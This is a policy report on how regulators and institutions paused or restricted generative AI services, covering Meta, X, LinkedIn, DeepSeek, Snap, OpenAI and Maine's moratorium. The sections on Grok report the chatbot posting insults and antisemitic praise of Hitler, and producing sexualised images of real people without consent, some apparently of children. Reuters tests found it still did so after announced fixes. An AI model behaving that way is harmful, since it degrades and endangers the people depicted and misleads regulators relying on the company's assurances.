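The companies had their own reasons to suspend the feature, however. Chinese criminal law has punished people who illegally supply answers to national exams since 2015, and the Interim Measures tell providers to restrict functions when they find users breaking the law. In 2021 a candidate in Hubei province photographed part of the mathematics paper and uploaded it to a homework app, and such apps have since switched off photo searches during the exam. A chatbot company that left the feature on would have risked a national scandal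 for four days' use. Official coordination is likely, given how closely the state polices the gaokao, but nobody has shown that the state ordered the suspension.

Exam halls already ban phones, so the suspension was a second safeguard against a small number of cheats. It was crude because it applied to everyone in the country. University students complained online that they could no longer upload pictures for their coursework, and one said they were going back to ChatGPT.

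## When have regulators stopped companies training on people's data?

In July 2024 Brazil's data protection authority, the ANPD, ordered Meta to stop training generative AI on Brazilians' personal data. It allowed Meta to resume two months later. In December it ordered the social network X to stop using children's data for such training. The same year, Britain's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) got Meta and LinkedIn to pause similar training without formally banning it. Meta restarted in Britain after three months and LinkedIn after more than a year.

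Each of these measures removed one country's users from a company's training data, or only its minors in X's case, but none stopped a company from training a model. Meta released Llama 3.1, its largest language model until then, on 23 July 2024, three weeks into the Brazilian suspension. Most of the training was probably over by July, but even if issued earlier, the order would not have prevented Meta from training the model on posts by people outside Brazil.

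### Legitimate interests and the right to object

Under both Brazilian and British law, a company needs a legal ground for using personal data, even data from public posts. Consent is one ground, but Meta relied on another, "legitimate interests". This lets a company use data without consent if the company has a lawful purpose, needs the data for that purpose and does not override the rights of the people concerned. The company weighs these interests itself and records the result in a "balancing test", though a regulator may later disagree with it.

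When a company relies on legitimate interests instead of asking for consent, the main protection for users is the right to object. Users who do nothing have their data included in training, whereas under consent it would be left out. In Brazil, Article 18 of the data protection law (the LGPD) grants the right to object only where the company has broken the law, so the right as written is narrower than the objection forms companies now offer.

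Objecting to the use of personal data is much more effective before training than after it, because developers have no easy, reliable way to remove one person's posts from a trained model. Regulators therefore put considerable effort into notice periods and the number of clicks needed to reach an objection form.

### Brazil's order against Meta

According to The Brazilian Report (2024), Meta announced on its Brazilian blog on 22 May 2024 that it might use public posts, photos and captions for some of its generative AI features. On 4 June it messaged users in the EU and Britain about a similar change, but not users in Brazil, according to a complaint by Idec (2024), a Brazilian consumer group. The new privacy policy took effect on 26 June, the day of Idec's complaint.

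Idec later said its complaint had led to the order, a claim the ANPD (2025) recorded in a technical note without ruling on it. The complaint may have helped, but the ANPD had promised to act about two weeks before the order, when Idec had not yet written to it.

On 2 July the ANPD issued its suspension order, formally a "preventive measure". The order suspended the part of Meta's privacy policy on AI training and required Meta to stop using personal data for this purpose in all its products. Campos Thomaz's *ANPD orders precautionary suspension of processing of personal data* (2024), a law firm's summary, notes that the order also protected people who do not use Meta's platforms. An example is someone who appears in a friend's photograph.

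The fine for disobeying was 50,000 reais a day, or about $8,800. If Meta had ignored the order for all 59 days, it would have owed roughly 3 million reais. That is a trivial sum for a company of its size, so the fine alone can hardly explain why Meta complied. The authority could also impose heavier penalties at the end of its investigation, and Meta wanted to launch an AI assistant in Brazil.

Meta asked the ANPD to lift the suspension or at least allow more time to certify that it had stopped using the data for training. On 10 July the board refused to lift it. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, Meta had described safeguards it intended to introduce but had given no dates and no evidence that any were working. The board accepted that Meta could not technically confirm a complete stop within the original five working days, and Digital Policy Alert's *Upheld preventive measures in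 ANPD investigation into Meta's privacy policy* records an extension of five more. Meta also had five working days to present a compliance plan. The ANPD approved the plan and lifted the general suspension on 30 August, but kept the ban on using minors' data.

#### Four concerns and a compliance plan

The ANPD doubted that legitimate interests could justify the training. Public posts and photos can reveal a person's religion, politics, health or sex life. The LGPD treats such information as sensitive and does not allow its use on the basis of legitimate interests. Even for ordinary data, the use had to match users' reasonable expectations. People had posted mainly for friends and family, in some cases years before Meta proposed to train a chatbot on their posts.

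Meta had also told Brazilians too little about the change. It notified Europeans by email and in its apps, while Brazilians had to find the change in its online privacy centre. The authority had already asked Meta to improve its privacy policy in 2021.

Users who did learn of the change had trouble objecting. Migalhas, a Brazilian legal news site, reported that objecting took three clicks in Europe and eight in Brazil. This difficulty weakened Meta's legal case, because a company that relies on legitimate interests must give people a workable way to refuse.

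Finally, the LGPD requires companies to handle children's data in the child's "best interest". Meta's policy did not explain how training a model on teenagers' photographs would benefit them, or what would reduce the risks. Data Privacy Brasil, a research organisation, supported the order in Desinformante's *Nota 004.2024. Decisao da ANPD sobre IA generativa* (2024) and argued that companies should not exploit children's data commercially.

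| Concern | What Meta agreed to do | What remained unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Replace identifying details with codes during pre-training and guard against re-identification | Whether legitimate interests can justify the training |
| Transparency | Notify users by email and in the apps at least 30 days ahead; publish a clearer privacy notice and banners | Whether Meta had already used Brazilians' data before the suspension, and what would happen to it |
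| Obstacles to objecting | Link directly to a form that takes fewer clicks, for users and non-users | How simple a form must be to satisfy the law |
| Children's data | Use no data from the accounts of under-18s | How Meta would enforce this |

Meta's plan dealt fairly well with notice and objections, but was much weaker on the legal basis for using people's data. Replacing people's names with codes makes them harder to identify but doesn't create a legal basis. The ANPD left that question to the main investigation and let Meta resume training because it considered the immediate risk of harm under control.

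Digital Policy Alert describes the term on children as covering minors' accounts, but parents post many pictures of their children from their own accounts. The ANPD did not specify in its decision how Meta would find these pictures and exclude them from training.

Reuters' *Meta to inform Brazilians how it uses their personal data* (2024) reported that Meta began sending the notices on 3 September and that users could refuse the use of their data. Under the plan, Meta had to give at least 30 days' notice, so it could not lawfully begin training on Brazilian adults' posts before early October.

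#### Meta withdraws its AI features

In mid-July, during the suspension, Meta switched off the generative AI features it already offered in Brazil while it dealt with the ANPD's questions. It also held back its assistant, Meta AI, because of the order, according to TRPlane. The assistant launched in Brazil in October 2024, after the ANPD had accepted the compliance plan.

The ANPD had not asked for any of this. It had prohibited only a use of data in training, and a model trained on other people's data could still have made stickers for Brazilians. Italy's 2023 order, by contrast, covered all of OpenAI's processing of Italians' personal data, so OpenAI could hardly have kept ChatGPT available there.

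Meta may have withdrawn the feature out of caution, since an AI feature collects new data from its users and the ANPD had just suspended Meta's policy on training with such data. The withdrawal also put some pressure on the ANPD, because Brazilians could now see what they were losing because of the dispute. There is no good evidence about which motive mattered more. The withdrawal was geoblocking, which Meta could have ended at any time.

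### Did the ANPD punish Meta for being open?

Meta complained that it was more transparent than many competitors that had trained on public content, and Migalhas notes that Meta compared itself favourably with Google and OpenAI. The complaint has some merit, because regulators find it easiest to act against a practice that a company has announced, and may not notice a developer that quietly collects the same posts from the web. If disclosure leads to a suspension, other companies have a reason to disclose less.

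The ANPD does not appear to have directly explained its choice of company. Miriam Wimmer, the director whose opinion the board adopted, defended the order in an interview on the day it was published. Congresso em Foco, a Brazilian political news site, quotes the official justification, which explains only the urgency: an imminent risk of serious harm to people's fundamental rights that would be difficult or impossible to repair.

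Meta's record in Brazil still weakens its complaint. It had shown in Europe that it could notify people individually, but it chose not to do so in Brazil, which has about 102 million active Facebook accounts. The ANPD objected to poor disclosure, so Meta cannot claim much credit for having disclosed. By the end of the year, the ANPD had also issued an order against X, which makes the comparison with Google and OpenAI less troubling than if it had pursued Meta alone.

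### The order against X

In July 2024 an X user noticed that the company had opted all users into letting it train the chatbot Grok on their data, without telling them. Brazil's data protection authority, the ANPD, opened an inquiry that month. X then announced a policy, effective 15 November, that also allowed other companies to train AI on its users' data. The ANPD said it would call in X's representatives and might take further measures if it saw a risk of serious harm, Brasil de Fato reported.

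In December 2024, Brazil's data protection authority (ANPD) gave X five working days to stop using the data of under-18s to train generative AI. Human Rights Watch's *Brazil Bans X from Using Children to Power Its AI* dates the order 16 December, while Digital Policy Alert's *Issued ANPD supervisory decision requiring Meta to suspend processing of personal data*, whose title mistakenly names Meta instead of X, dates it 13 December. X also had to disable the data-sharing option for minors, according to MLex's *Brazil's ANPD orders X to stop processing minors' data* (2024).

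Other terms required X to remove the phrase "for any purpose" from its account of how it might use people's data. X also had to explain whether its balancing test and its privacy risk assessment applied to Brazil, because both documents referred to the EU, Britain and a few neighbouring countries.

X could continue to train on Brazilian adults' posts. This is consistent with the Meta case, in which the ANPD had accepted such training as long as adults received notice and could refuse, but had not decided that the law permits it.

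Human Rights Watch welcomed the order and wrote that Brazilian law also requires a parent's specific consent before a company uses a child's data. The Future of Privacy Forum describes a looser rule, under which a company may rely on legitimate interests if it can show that the use serves the child's best interest. This rule matches the ANPD's guidance and lets a company argue in future that some kinds of training are good for children, though neither Meta nor X had managed to show this.

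### What became of the two Brazilian cases

Neither investigation appears to have produced a final decision by early December 2026. The Meta inquiry was still open in 2025, when Idec and Instituto Alana, a children's rights group, were asking to take part. The ANPD's technical note proposed letting outside groups contribute to such cases, normally with a single submission and access only to public documents. In a separate case, a Brazilian court barred Meta in November 2026 from using news content without authorisation, as InfoMoney's *Justiça proíbe Meta de usar conteúdo jornalístico sem autorização* (2026) reported.

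The inspection of X's Grok training appeared to be still open in January 2026, when a technical note described it in the present tense and mentioned no outcome (ANPD, 2026). X had told inspectors that its security team considered the overall security risks minimal, and the safeguards it described concerned text. By January, officials were investigating sexualised images that people had made with Grok, and they suggested that X had underestimated the risks.

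Only the ban on using minors' data lasted. ANPD's *Relatório de Ciclo de Monitoramento*, which covers the period up to June 2025, lists the end of training on children's data as a result of the authority's preventive measures. The companies' training sets have not been publicly audited, so outsiders largely have to trust that the companies are complying.

### Britain's pauses without a ban

#### Meta

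Meta had planned to start using British users' posts to train generative AI on 26 June 2024, the same day as in Brazil. After users complained, the ICO asked the company to pause and review its plans. Meta agreed, and the ICO announced the pause on 14 June in its *Statement in response to Meta's plans to train generative AI* (2024). The Brazilian order, by contrast, came six days after the planned start.

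Meta announced on 13 September that it would resume training on UK posts. It again relied on legitimate interests and would use information only from adults' accounts, according to Lewis Silkin's *Meta pushes forward using personal data for AI training* (2024). It promised to notify people in its apps, and gave users a simpler way to object and more time to do so. Which?'s *Facebook and Instagram plans to use UK posts to train AI models* explained that people who had already objected did not need to do so again. In a statement quoted in ITPro's *Meta will go ahead with plans to use UK data*, Meta argued that its models would now reflect "British culture, history, and idiom". A model still works when a regulator keeps one country's posts out of its training data, though it may reflect that country less well.

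The ICO (2024) stressed that it had not approved the plan and that Meta remained responsible for showing that it complied with the law. This keeps the regulator free to act later but gives users little to rely on. The ICO issued only two short statements, whereas the ANPD had published its reasons and the main commitments it accepted from Meta.

Open Rights Group, a British digital rights organisation, had asked for a binding order against training without opt-in consent. It called the outcome a failure in *ICO fails UK Meta users*. The ICO (2024) answered the group's letter of 15 July on 25 September, twelve days after Meta's announcement. It said it had noted the complaint and discussed the group's concerns with Meta.

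The group is right that a company can abandon a request more easily than an order. The ICO had stronger tools, and in October 2023 it had threatened Snap with an enforcement notice over a chatbot. Still, British users got much the same protections as Brazilians, and the British pause lasted a month longer. A binding order would have improved accountability more than it changed the terms, unless the ICO had also insisted on consent.

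#### LinkedIn

In September 2024, members of LinkedIn, the professional network owned by Microsoft, discovered that a default setting let LinkedIn train generative AI on their data. The company had excluded members in the EU but not those in Britain. It suspended training on British members' data after the ICO, Britain's data protection regulator, raised concerns. The ICO welcomed the suspension on 20 September.

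LinkedIn's pause lasted until 3 November 2025. The company announced the restart about six weeks ahead, so members could opt out before training began, which they could not do the first time. It relied on legitimate interests as its legal basis and said it would use profile details and public posts but not private messages. The setting was still on by default, and switching it off stops future use but does not withdraw data LinkedIn has already used.

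## When have chatbots been taken off the market, and what brought them back?

Regulators who object to a chatbot usually leave it on the market while they argue with its maker. In February 2025, however, South Korea's privacy regulator persuaded DeepSeek to stop new downloads of its app for about ten weeks. In January 2026, Indonesia, Malaysia and the Philippines blocked Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, for about one to three weeks. In all four countries, the chatbot returned because the company had made or promised changes, but the authorities do not appear to have published proof that all the changes worked.

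### South Korea and DeepSeek

DeepSeek entered the South Korean market on 15 January 2025 and became famous worldwide that month after claiming to have built a leading model at a fraction of the usual cost. About 1.2 million people there used it on their smartphones in the fourth week of January, second only to ChatGPT, according to a market estimate in the Associated Press's *South Korea pauses downloads of DeepSeek's AI apps due to privacy concerns* (2025).

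On 31 January the Personal Information Protection Commission, South Korea's data protection authority, asked DeepSeek's head office how it collected and used personal data. The commission also began testing the service itself. DeepSeek, which had no representative in the country, appointed a law firm on 10 February and admitted that it had paid too little attention to Korean law when it launched worldwide. The app disappeared from the Korean versions of Apple's and Google's stores at 6 p.m. on Saturday 15 February, and the commission announced the suspension the following Monday, according to Asia Business Daily's *DeepSeek App New Downloads Suspended* (2025).

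#### Did DeepSeek act on advice or under an order?

DeepSeek suspended downloads on the commission's advice. The commission's press release, quoted in Fortune (2025), said it had "recommended" a temporary suspension because the necessary improvements would take a long time, and that DeepSeek had "accepted". Nam Seok, the commission's head of investigations, repeated in April that the company had acted voluntarily and that no measure by the commission had required the suspension. Digital Policy Alert's *Personal Information Protection Commission adopted an order temporarily banning DeepSeek* (2025) is therefore wrong about the suspension's legal form, as were the many headlines about a Korean ban.

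The company still had less freedom than the word "voluntary" implies. The commission had already found that data about DeepSeek's users was going to ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, and a company that rejected its advice could expect a formal case. On 27 March the commission's chair, Ko Hak-soo, told reporters that both sides would need to agree the preparations were sufficient before downloads resumed, according to Asia Business Daily's *DeepSeek intends to comply with domestic laws* (2025). A month later Nam said the decision was DeepSeek's alone, provided it accepted and carried out the commission's recommendations. Legally, DeepSeek could have restored the app at any time, but it waited until the commission had published its findings and then did so within four days.

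Advice was faster than an order, which would have required a finding that DeepSeek had broken the law. Downloads ended fifteen days after the commission's first letter, when the formal inspection had barely started.

#### Why the website stayed open

People who had already installed the app could keep using it, and the website remained open to everyone. The commission asked these users not to enter personal information. In Asia Business Daily's *Existing Users Advised Not to Enter Personal Information*, Nam said the commission went no further because DeepSeek had no suitable way to deal with apps already on phones and because the nature of the internet made blocking difficult.

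His explanation is only partly convincing. Deleting an app from a million phones is hard, but the company can make the app useless by blocking its requests to the servers, as OpenAI did to Italian users in 2023. Leaving the app working for existing users mattered because their prompts, the text they typed into the chatbot, apparently kept going to a ByteDance affiliate for weeks after the suspension began. Most accounts date the end of those transfers to 10 April, though one Korean report gives 10 March.

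#### The findings of April 2025

The commission finished inspecting DeepSeek in a little over two months, compared with about five months in 2024 for six AI services, including those of OpenAI, Google and Microsoft. On 24 April it announced that DeepSeek had sent Korean users' data to three companies in China and one in the United States without asking for consent or mentioning the transfers in its privacy policy.

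Most of this was information about devices, networks and apps, but DeepSeek had also sent the full text of users' prompts to Beijing Volcano Engine Technology, the ByteDance affiliate. DeepSeek replied that Volcano was a separate legal entity and that it used Volcano's cloud services to fix security weaknesses and improve the user experience. The commission told DeepSeek that sending prompts was unnecessary for those purposes. This was a fair objection, since a company can usually find security flaws and interface problems without reading users' prompts. Nam said in Korea JoongAng Daily's *DeepSeek ordered to revise personal data policies, delete mishandled user information* (2025) that "other generative AI models like ChatGPT also transfer data abroad," but that DeepSeek had neither informed users nor obtained permission.

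Radio Free Asia's *China’s DeepSeek transferred South Korean user info overseas* (2025) reported the commission's estimate that the transfers might have affected around 1.5 million users, based on about 50,000 daily users over one month. That is 50,000 multiplied by 30, so the commission seems to have counted someone who used the app every day as 30 users. The true number of people could be much lower, but that is hard to reconcile with the market estimate of 1.2 million smartphone users in a single week.

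DeepSeek also trained its models on users' prompts without letting users opt out. It claimed not to collect data from children under 14, but did not ask new users their age. Its privacy policy was available only in Chinese and English, and omitted details that Korean law requires, such as how the company destroys data and whom to contact about it. In the policy, DeepSeek also reserved the right to collect "keystroke patterns and rhythms", which can help to identify a person. The company said it had written this passage before deciding what to collect and had never gathered such data.

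#### What DeepSeek had done when downloads resumed

The commission issued corrective recommendations, which it uses for clear violations of the law, and improvement recommendations, which it uses where a violation is uncertain but the company should still change something. Corrective recommendations are not binding at first. But if a company accepts them within ten days, the law treats them as a corrective order, and the company has 60 days to report what it has done, according to Asia Business Daily's *DeepSeek Sanctioned by PIPC for Unauthorized Overseas Transfer of Data*.

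DeepSeek started making changes long before it received the list. It began letting users opt out of training on 17 March and submitted a Korean privacy policy on 28 March. Downloads resumed on 28 April, before all of the changes were finished and confirmed.

| Recommendation | Kind | Position on 28 April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Establish a legal basis for transfers abroad | Corrective | New policy named the four recipients and let users refuse |
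| Destroy the prompts already sent to Volcano | Corrective | Not verified |
| Publish a privacy policy in Korean | Corrective | Done |
| Follow the commission's extra safeguards for AI services | Improvement | DeepSeek had agreed |
| Find and destroy children's data | Improvement | Age check added; no public confirmation about data already collected |
| Improve security across its systems | Improvement | Several known weaknesses fixed |
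| Appoint a domestic representative | Improvement | Law firm appointed in February |

The new policy still let DeepSeek send a user's data to all four companies unless the user emailed DeepSeek to object. Korean law allows some transfers without consent if the company needs them to provide the service and discloses them in its policy. The commission had said that sending prompts was unnecessary, and DeepSeek had stopped doing so.

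A commission official, asked whether Volcano had destroyed the prompts it already held, said this could "only be confirmed after receiving the relevant materials", according to Asia Business Daily's *DeepSeek Resumes App Downloads in Korea After Two Months*. The commission did not object to the app's return, accepting a promise about past data because it had good evidence only about future data. Reuters' *DeepSeek available to download again in South Korea after suspension* (2025) reports that the commission described DeepSeek as free to resume after at least partly following the recommendations.

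#### What happened afterwards

The recommendations became binding orders under Article 63-2 of the Personal Information Protection Act when DeepSeek accepted them (Christakis and Raj, *DeepSeek One Year Later*, 2026). The commission planned at least two follow-up checks. On 28 May its vice-chairman met the deputy head of China's internet regulator in Beijing and held a roundtable with DeepSeek, TikTok and other Chinese companies, Asia Business Daily reported.

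Digital Policy Alert's *Personal Information Protection Commission issued investigation finding on DeepSeek* (2025) marks the case as concluded on 27 November 2025. The finding it lists for that day came out during a competition for the year's best examples of "proactive administration", where an audit would not be expected. The commission may well have confirmed that Volcano deleted the prompts, but it does not appear to have published the evidence.

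#### Why did DeepSeek cooperate in South Korea?

DeepSeek told Italy's data protection authority that EU law did not apply to it, and the resulting ban was still in force a year later. Christakis and Raj offer three reasons why the company behaved differently in South Korea. The Korean commission had a record of tough enforcement, and in a case about the payment company Kakao Pay it had ordered the destruction of AI models trained on unlawfully obtained data. Korean rules on local representatives made it easier to hold foreign companies to account. DeepSeek may also have valued the Korean market more than any single European one.

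The last reason has the best support, because Ko said in March that DeepSeek had told the commission it considered the Korean market important. The rules on representatives explain less. South Korea strengthened them only in April 2025, two months after DeepSeek began cooperating, and they concern foreign companies with business units in the country, whereas DeepSeek had appointed an outside law firm. Christakis and Raj also acknowledge that DeepSeek reportedly had fewer than 200 employees and faced a dozen regulators at once, so it may simply have dealt with some of them first.

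The commission's approach probably helped too, because DeepSeek could accept advice without conceding that it had broken the law and could describe the suspension as its own decision. The commission gave DeepSeek the formal list of violations only after the company had corrected many of them.

### Two warnings that left the chatbot running

#### Britain and Snap's My AI

Britain's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) threatened a complete halt to My AI, a chatbot in the messaging app Snapchat, but never imposed one. Snapchat's owner, Snap, launched My AI for paying subscribers on 27 February 2023 and for everyone on 19 April. The chatbot ran on OpenAI's technology and had several million British users, including children aged 13 to 17. The ICO opened an investigation in June.

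The case concerned the impact assessment that Article 35 of Britain's data protection law requires a company to write before it uses personal data in a way that is likely to put people at high risk. The assessment must describe what the company will do with the data, why it needs to, what the risks are and how it will reduce them. If a high risk remains, Article 36 requires the company to consult the regulator. Snap wrote its first assessment three days before the launch and revised it three times during 2023. Even the fourth version rated the risks in a table without explaining how Snap had reached the ratings, according to Anthony Collins' *Investigation into chatbot a warning shot for industry*.

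On 6 October 2023 the ICO issued Snap with a preliminary enforcement notice, a draft order on which the company may comment. The regulator warned that a final notice might require Snap to stop offering My AI in Britain until it had carried out an adequate assessment (ICO, *UK Information Commissioner issues preliminary enforcement notice against Snap*, 2023). Snap had three weeks to reply and risked a fine of up to £17.5 million or 4 per cent of its worldwide turnover (DAC Beachcroft, 2023). It said publicly that My AI had gone through "a robust legal and privacy review process".

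Snap produced a new assessment within seven weeks, dated 22 November 2023. On 21 May 2024, the ICO decided that this assessment complied with the law, and it also dropped the allegation under Article 36. My AI stayed available throughout. One of the ICO's directors told companies to treat the investigation as a "warning shot" (ICO, 2024).

By the ICO's own reasoning, Snap had offered a chatbot to children for almost nine months without the assessment that the law requires before launch, and it was not fined. Slaughter and May's *Insights from the ICO's Snap decision on GenAI enforcement* interpreted the outcome as showing that the regulator wanted to encourage innovation and worked with the company to reduce the risks. But the ICO did require Snap to show that it had put appropriate safeguards in place, as well as to improve its paperwork, and the threat of losing the British market got Snap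 to do so much faster than a contested order would have.

#### Japan and OpenAI

Japan's Personal Information Protection Commission only warned OpenAI and did not order it to stop anything. It published the warning on 2 June 2023, about a month after ChatGPT returned to Italy.

The commission was mainly concerned about sensitive information, such as medical history, criminal records and beliefs, which Japanese companies generally may not collect without consent. A developer that copies large parts of the web will inevitably collect some. The commission told OpenAI to try to avoid collecting such information, to remove as much as possible soon after collection, and, before training, to delete or anonymise any it still found. It also told OpenAI to respect requests not to collect data from particular people or sites, and to explain in Japanese, to users and everyone else, how it used personal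 data.

The commission issued guidance, which carries no penalty. If it had more serious concerns, it could issue a formal recommendation and then an order. A company that disobeys an order faces a fine of up to 100 million yen, about $700,000 at the time. The commission said it might take further action, but it set no deadline for OpenAI to comply and also spoke of the benefits of generative AI.

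The Japanese commission does not appear to have published an assessment of OpenAI's response or formally closed the matter, so it is hard to say what satisfied it, or whether anything did. ChatGPT remained available in Japan. The Japanese government was keen to attract AI companies, and Sam Altman had discussed opening an office there when he met the prime minister that April. The warning therefore put OpenAI on notice with almost no burden on anyone, but the public learned little about whether the company had changed how it collected data.

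### Restrictions over what Grok produced

Turkey and three Southeast Asian countries acted against Grok because of its output, whereas privacy regulators are mostly concerned with the data that goes into a chatbot. Grok has its own website and app and also replies to posts on X.

#### What did the Turkish court block?

The Turkish court order of 9 July 2025 blocked particular posts by Grok, not the chatbot itself, although many headlines that day announced a ban on Grok.

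Users had been asking Grok provocative questions in Turkish, and some of its answers contained vulgar insults to President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, his late mother and Mustafa Kemal Atatürk, the founder of the republic. Insulting the president is a crime in Turkey, punishable by up to four years in prison. The Ankara prosecutor opened an investigation and asked a criminal court to act under Article 8/A of the country's internet law, which covers threats to public order. Yaman Akdeniz, a law professor who tracks internet censorship in Turkey, reported that the authorities had identified about fifty posts and that the court had ordered them blocked and removed.

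Article 8/A requires the authorities to block the specific page if they can, and allows them to block the whole site only if that fails. Connections to X are encrypted, so an internet provider can see that a customer is visiting the site but not which post they are viewing. Only X can hide fifty posts from Turkish users while leaving the rest of the site visible. If it refused, the authorities would have to either tolerate the posts or block X.

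xAI also temporarily suspended Grok's text replies on X that week, in every country, while it dealt with a separate problem. Grok had begun to praise Hitler and post antisemitic remarks after the company changed its instructions. Turkish users who got no reply could easily have thought the court was responsible. xAI deleted the instruction that told Grok not to avoid "politically incorrect" claims and apologised on 12 July. The deletion probably made new insults less likely, but the scandal outside Turkey would have forced it anyway. The court order had never removed the chatbot, so it set no condition for restoring it.

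#### Indonesia, Malaysia and the Philippines

In the last days of 2025, many X users began asking Grok to edit photographs of real women to show them in bikinis or transparent clothing. Grok posted the results publicly, under the original pictures. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok had produced about three million sexualised images in eleven days, and that about 23,000 of them appeared to show children.

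On 10 January 2026, Indonesia became the first country to block Grok. Its communications minister, Meutya Hafid, called non-consensual sexual deepfakes a serious violation of human rights. Malaysia followed a day later. Its regulator, the Malaysian Communications and Multimedia Commission, had sent X and xAI two notices that month demanding effective safeguards. It found their replies inadequate because they relied mainly on users to report abuse. The Philippines announced its own block a few days later.

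| | Indonesia | Malaysia | Philippines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked | 10 January 2026 | 11 January 2026 | Mid-January 2026 |
| Legal power | Ministerial regulation of 2020 that forbids online services to carry or facilitate prohibited content | Communications and Multimedia Act 1998, which prohibits obscene and indecent content | Laws on cybercrime and child sexual abuse material |
| What the company undertook | Steps to improve the service and prevent misuse, set out in a letter from X | Additional safety measures, which X confirmed it had introduced | Removal of the image-manipulation function |
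| Access restored | 1 February, conditionally | 23 January | Announced on 21 January |

All three countries already had powers to block websites, which they had used against gambling and pornography, so none needed a new law for AI. Each block covered all of Grok's own service, including ordinary text answers, because of one function. X stayed open in all three countries, although most of the images had spread there, and Grok's account on X kept answering at least some Malaysian users. Blocking X would have been far more disruptive, so the governments' choice is understandable, but it left X to deal with much of the original problem.

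X began restricting the function before any of the blocks. Around 9 January it limited image generation through Grok's account to paying subscribers. Critics said this amounted to charging for abuse. On 14 January X announced that the account would no longer edit pictures of real people into revealing clothing for any user. By then British and Californian authorities were also investigating, and the European Commission was demanding explanations. The Southeast Asian blocks added to that pressure, but there is no good way to separate their effect from that of the other governments' actions.

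The companies' commitments differed in strength. The Philippine authorities obtained the most specific one, xAI's agreement to remove the function that worried them. Malaysia accepted X's confirmation that new safeguards were in place and promised to keep monitoring. Indonesia waited longest, said it would test the measures X had described, and reserved the right to block Grok again if it found further violations.

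Reuters journalists tested Grok in mid-January and again at the end of the month, using photographs of themselves and colleagues. They told it that the person in the picture had not consented, and in some cases that the images would humiliate them. Grok still produced sexualised pictures in response to most of the requests, even after Malaysia and the Philippines had restored access. The results show that X's announcement of 14 January was an unreliable guide to what Grok would do. They do not prove that xAI broke its promises in Malaysia or the Philippines, because the journalists were not testing from those countries.

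### Which demands could a regulator check?

The Korean-language privacy policy was the easiest of DeepSeek's obligations to confirm, because a regulator can quickly read a policy and compare it with the law. But a policy can misstate what a company does. DeepSeek's policy omitted its transfers to Volcano and included the collection of keystroke patterns, which DeepSeek said had never happened. Snap's impact assessment was a better test because the ICO could question its reasoning and ask for evidence of the safeguards, although even an excellent assessment does not guarantee that a chatbot behaves well.

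Regulators can check some data flows by watching what an app sends. Within about two weeks of its first letter, the Korean commission had tested the DeepSeek app and found problems with its communication with third parties. The same kind of test could confirm that the app had stopped contacting a particular server, but not what DeepSeek's computers in China passed on to other companies there. It also could not show whether Volcano had deleted data or kept a backup, so an inspector in Seoul would have had to rely on documents from the companies involved. Japan's demands were even harder to verify, because OpenAI does not publish its training data and the Japanese commission did not say how much sensitive information it would tolerate.

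Model behaviour is the easiest for outsiders to check, since a journalist with a phone can test it without the company's permission or access to its internal records. Even one forbidden image shows that a safeguard has failed, but testing cannot show that the safeguard will hold, because users can rephrase a request and the company can change the model the next day. A regulator therefore has to decide how many failures it will accept. China's standard for chatbots sets fixed numbers of test questions and minimum pass rates. Indonesia and Malaysia do not appear to have published any comparable threshold for Grok, so neither the public nor xAI could know exactly what would count as a further violation.

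The Philippine demand largely avoided this problem. If a company removes photo editing entirely, a tester can check just by uploading an ordinary photograph and asking the chatbot to edit it. But people also lose harmless uses, such as brightening a holiday picture or removing a stranger from the background.

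## Why did public offices and schools ban generative AI, and when did they allow it again?

Between January 2023 and March 2024, several government offices and school systems in the United States and Australia banned generative AI for their staff or pupils. The offices mainly feared that employees would paste confidential data into a chatbot. Schools worried that pupils would cheat or rely on the software instead of thinking for themselves. New York City's schools lifted their block after four months, while Maine's state government and most Australian school systems lifted their bans after about a year. The US House of Representatives allowed Microsoft's Copilot after eighteen months. Most of these institutions then permitted only certain tools or uses, and New York City has since partly returned to a ban.

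### Maine's moratorium

On 21 June 2023 Maine's IT office, MaineIT, prohibited the state's executive branch from adopting or using generative AI for at least six months. MaineIT's *Cybersecurity Directive 2023-03* (2023) covered all state business, including work done at home, and every device connected to the state network. It applied to ChatGPT and similar chatbots, and to software that generates images, music, computer code or voices.

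MaineIT gave several reasons for its ban: outsiders could not see how the systems worked, staff might accidentally disclose personal or business data, and the tools could produce believable misinformation and help with phishing (fraudulent messages that trick people into giving up passwords). Phishing is a weak reason for a staff ban, which does not stop criminals outside the state government from using the tools. MaineIT cited no incident in the state in its directive and acknowledged that the full risk "remains unknown". A spokesperson quoted in StateScoop's *Maine taps brakes on ChatGPT use* added that the technology can produce "uncontrolled results", with possible legal, financial and reputational consequences.

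The moratorium had two exceptions. An agency could ask MaineIT for a waiver, and chatbots that MaineIT had already approved could stay in use.

Brandon Pugh of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, told StateScoop that he doubted much would be different in six months, and said officials could already use good frameworks, such as the one from the federal National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). He had a point. The policy that eventually replaced the moratorium lists the NIST framework and the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights among its sources, and both were available before the moratorium began. But these are general documents that don't specify whether a civil servant may use ChatGPT to draft a press release, so MaineIT still had to write rules at that level of detail.

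MaineIT extended its six-month moratorium to 31 March 2024 to get more time to study the technology. Sharon Huntley, a spokeswoman for its parent department, said the state used the pause to assess security and privacy threats, examine bias and ethical problems, and review federal guidance.

#### When did the moratorium end?

Huntley dates Maine's guiding principles and acceptable use policy to early 2024, which would fit the moratorium ending on 31 March. But the posted text, the Maine Office of Information Technology's *Generative Artificial Intelligence (GenAI) Policy*, gives 19 July 2024 as its first issue date and states that it supersedes the moratorium.

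MaineIT may have used an earlier version of the policy internally from the spring. If not, agencies either went about three and a half months without a moratorium or a policy, or treated the moratorium as still in force. The statement that the policy supersedes the moratorium does not show that the moratorium was still in force, since officials often cancel orders that have already lapsed. It is safest to say that the moratorium ended between the end of March and 19 July 2024.

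#### The approved list

The policy still forbids most generative AI by default. MaineIT keeps a list of approved tools and uses on an internal web page, and anything not on the list is "expressly prohibited". Employees who break the rules can lose their jobs. During the moratorium, an agency that wanted a new tool had to request its own waiver. Now MaineIT can approve a tool for everyone. The public cannot see the list, so it is hard to tell how much the state allows.

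Staff who use an approved tool must have a person check its output before anyone acts on it. They may not enter confidential or copyrighted material, or let the tool make a final decision. An appendix limits AI's share of different kinds of document. AI may contribute up to about a quarter of a press release, with an acknowledgement, and more than three quarters of an email if a person edits it. No document may consist entirely of AI output, although the state has a standard notice for emergency translations that nobody has checked yet.

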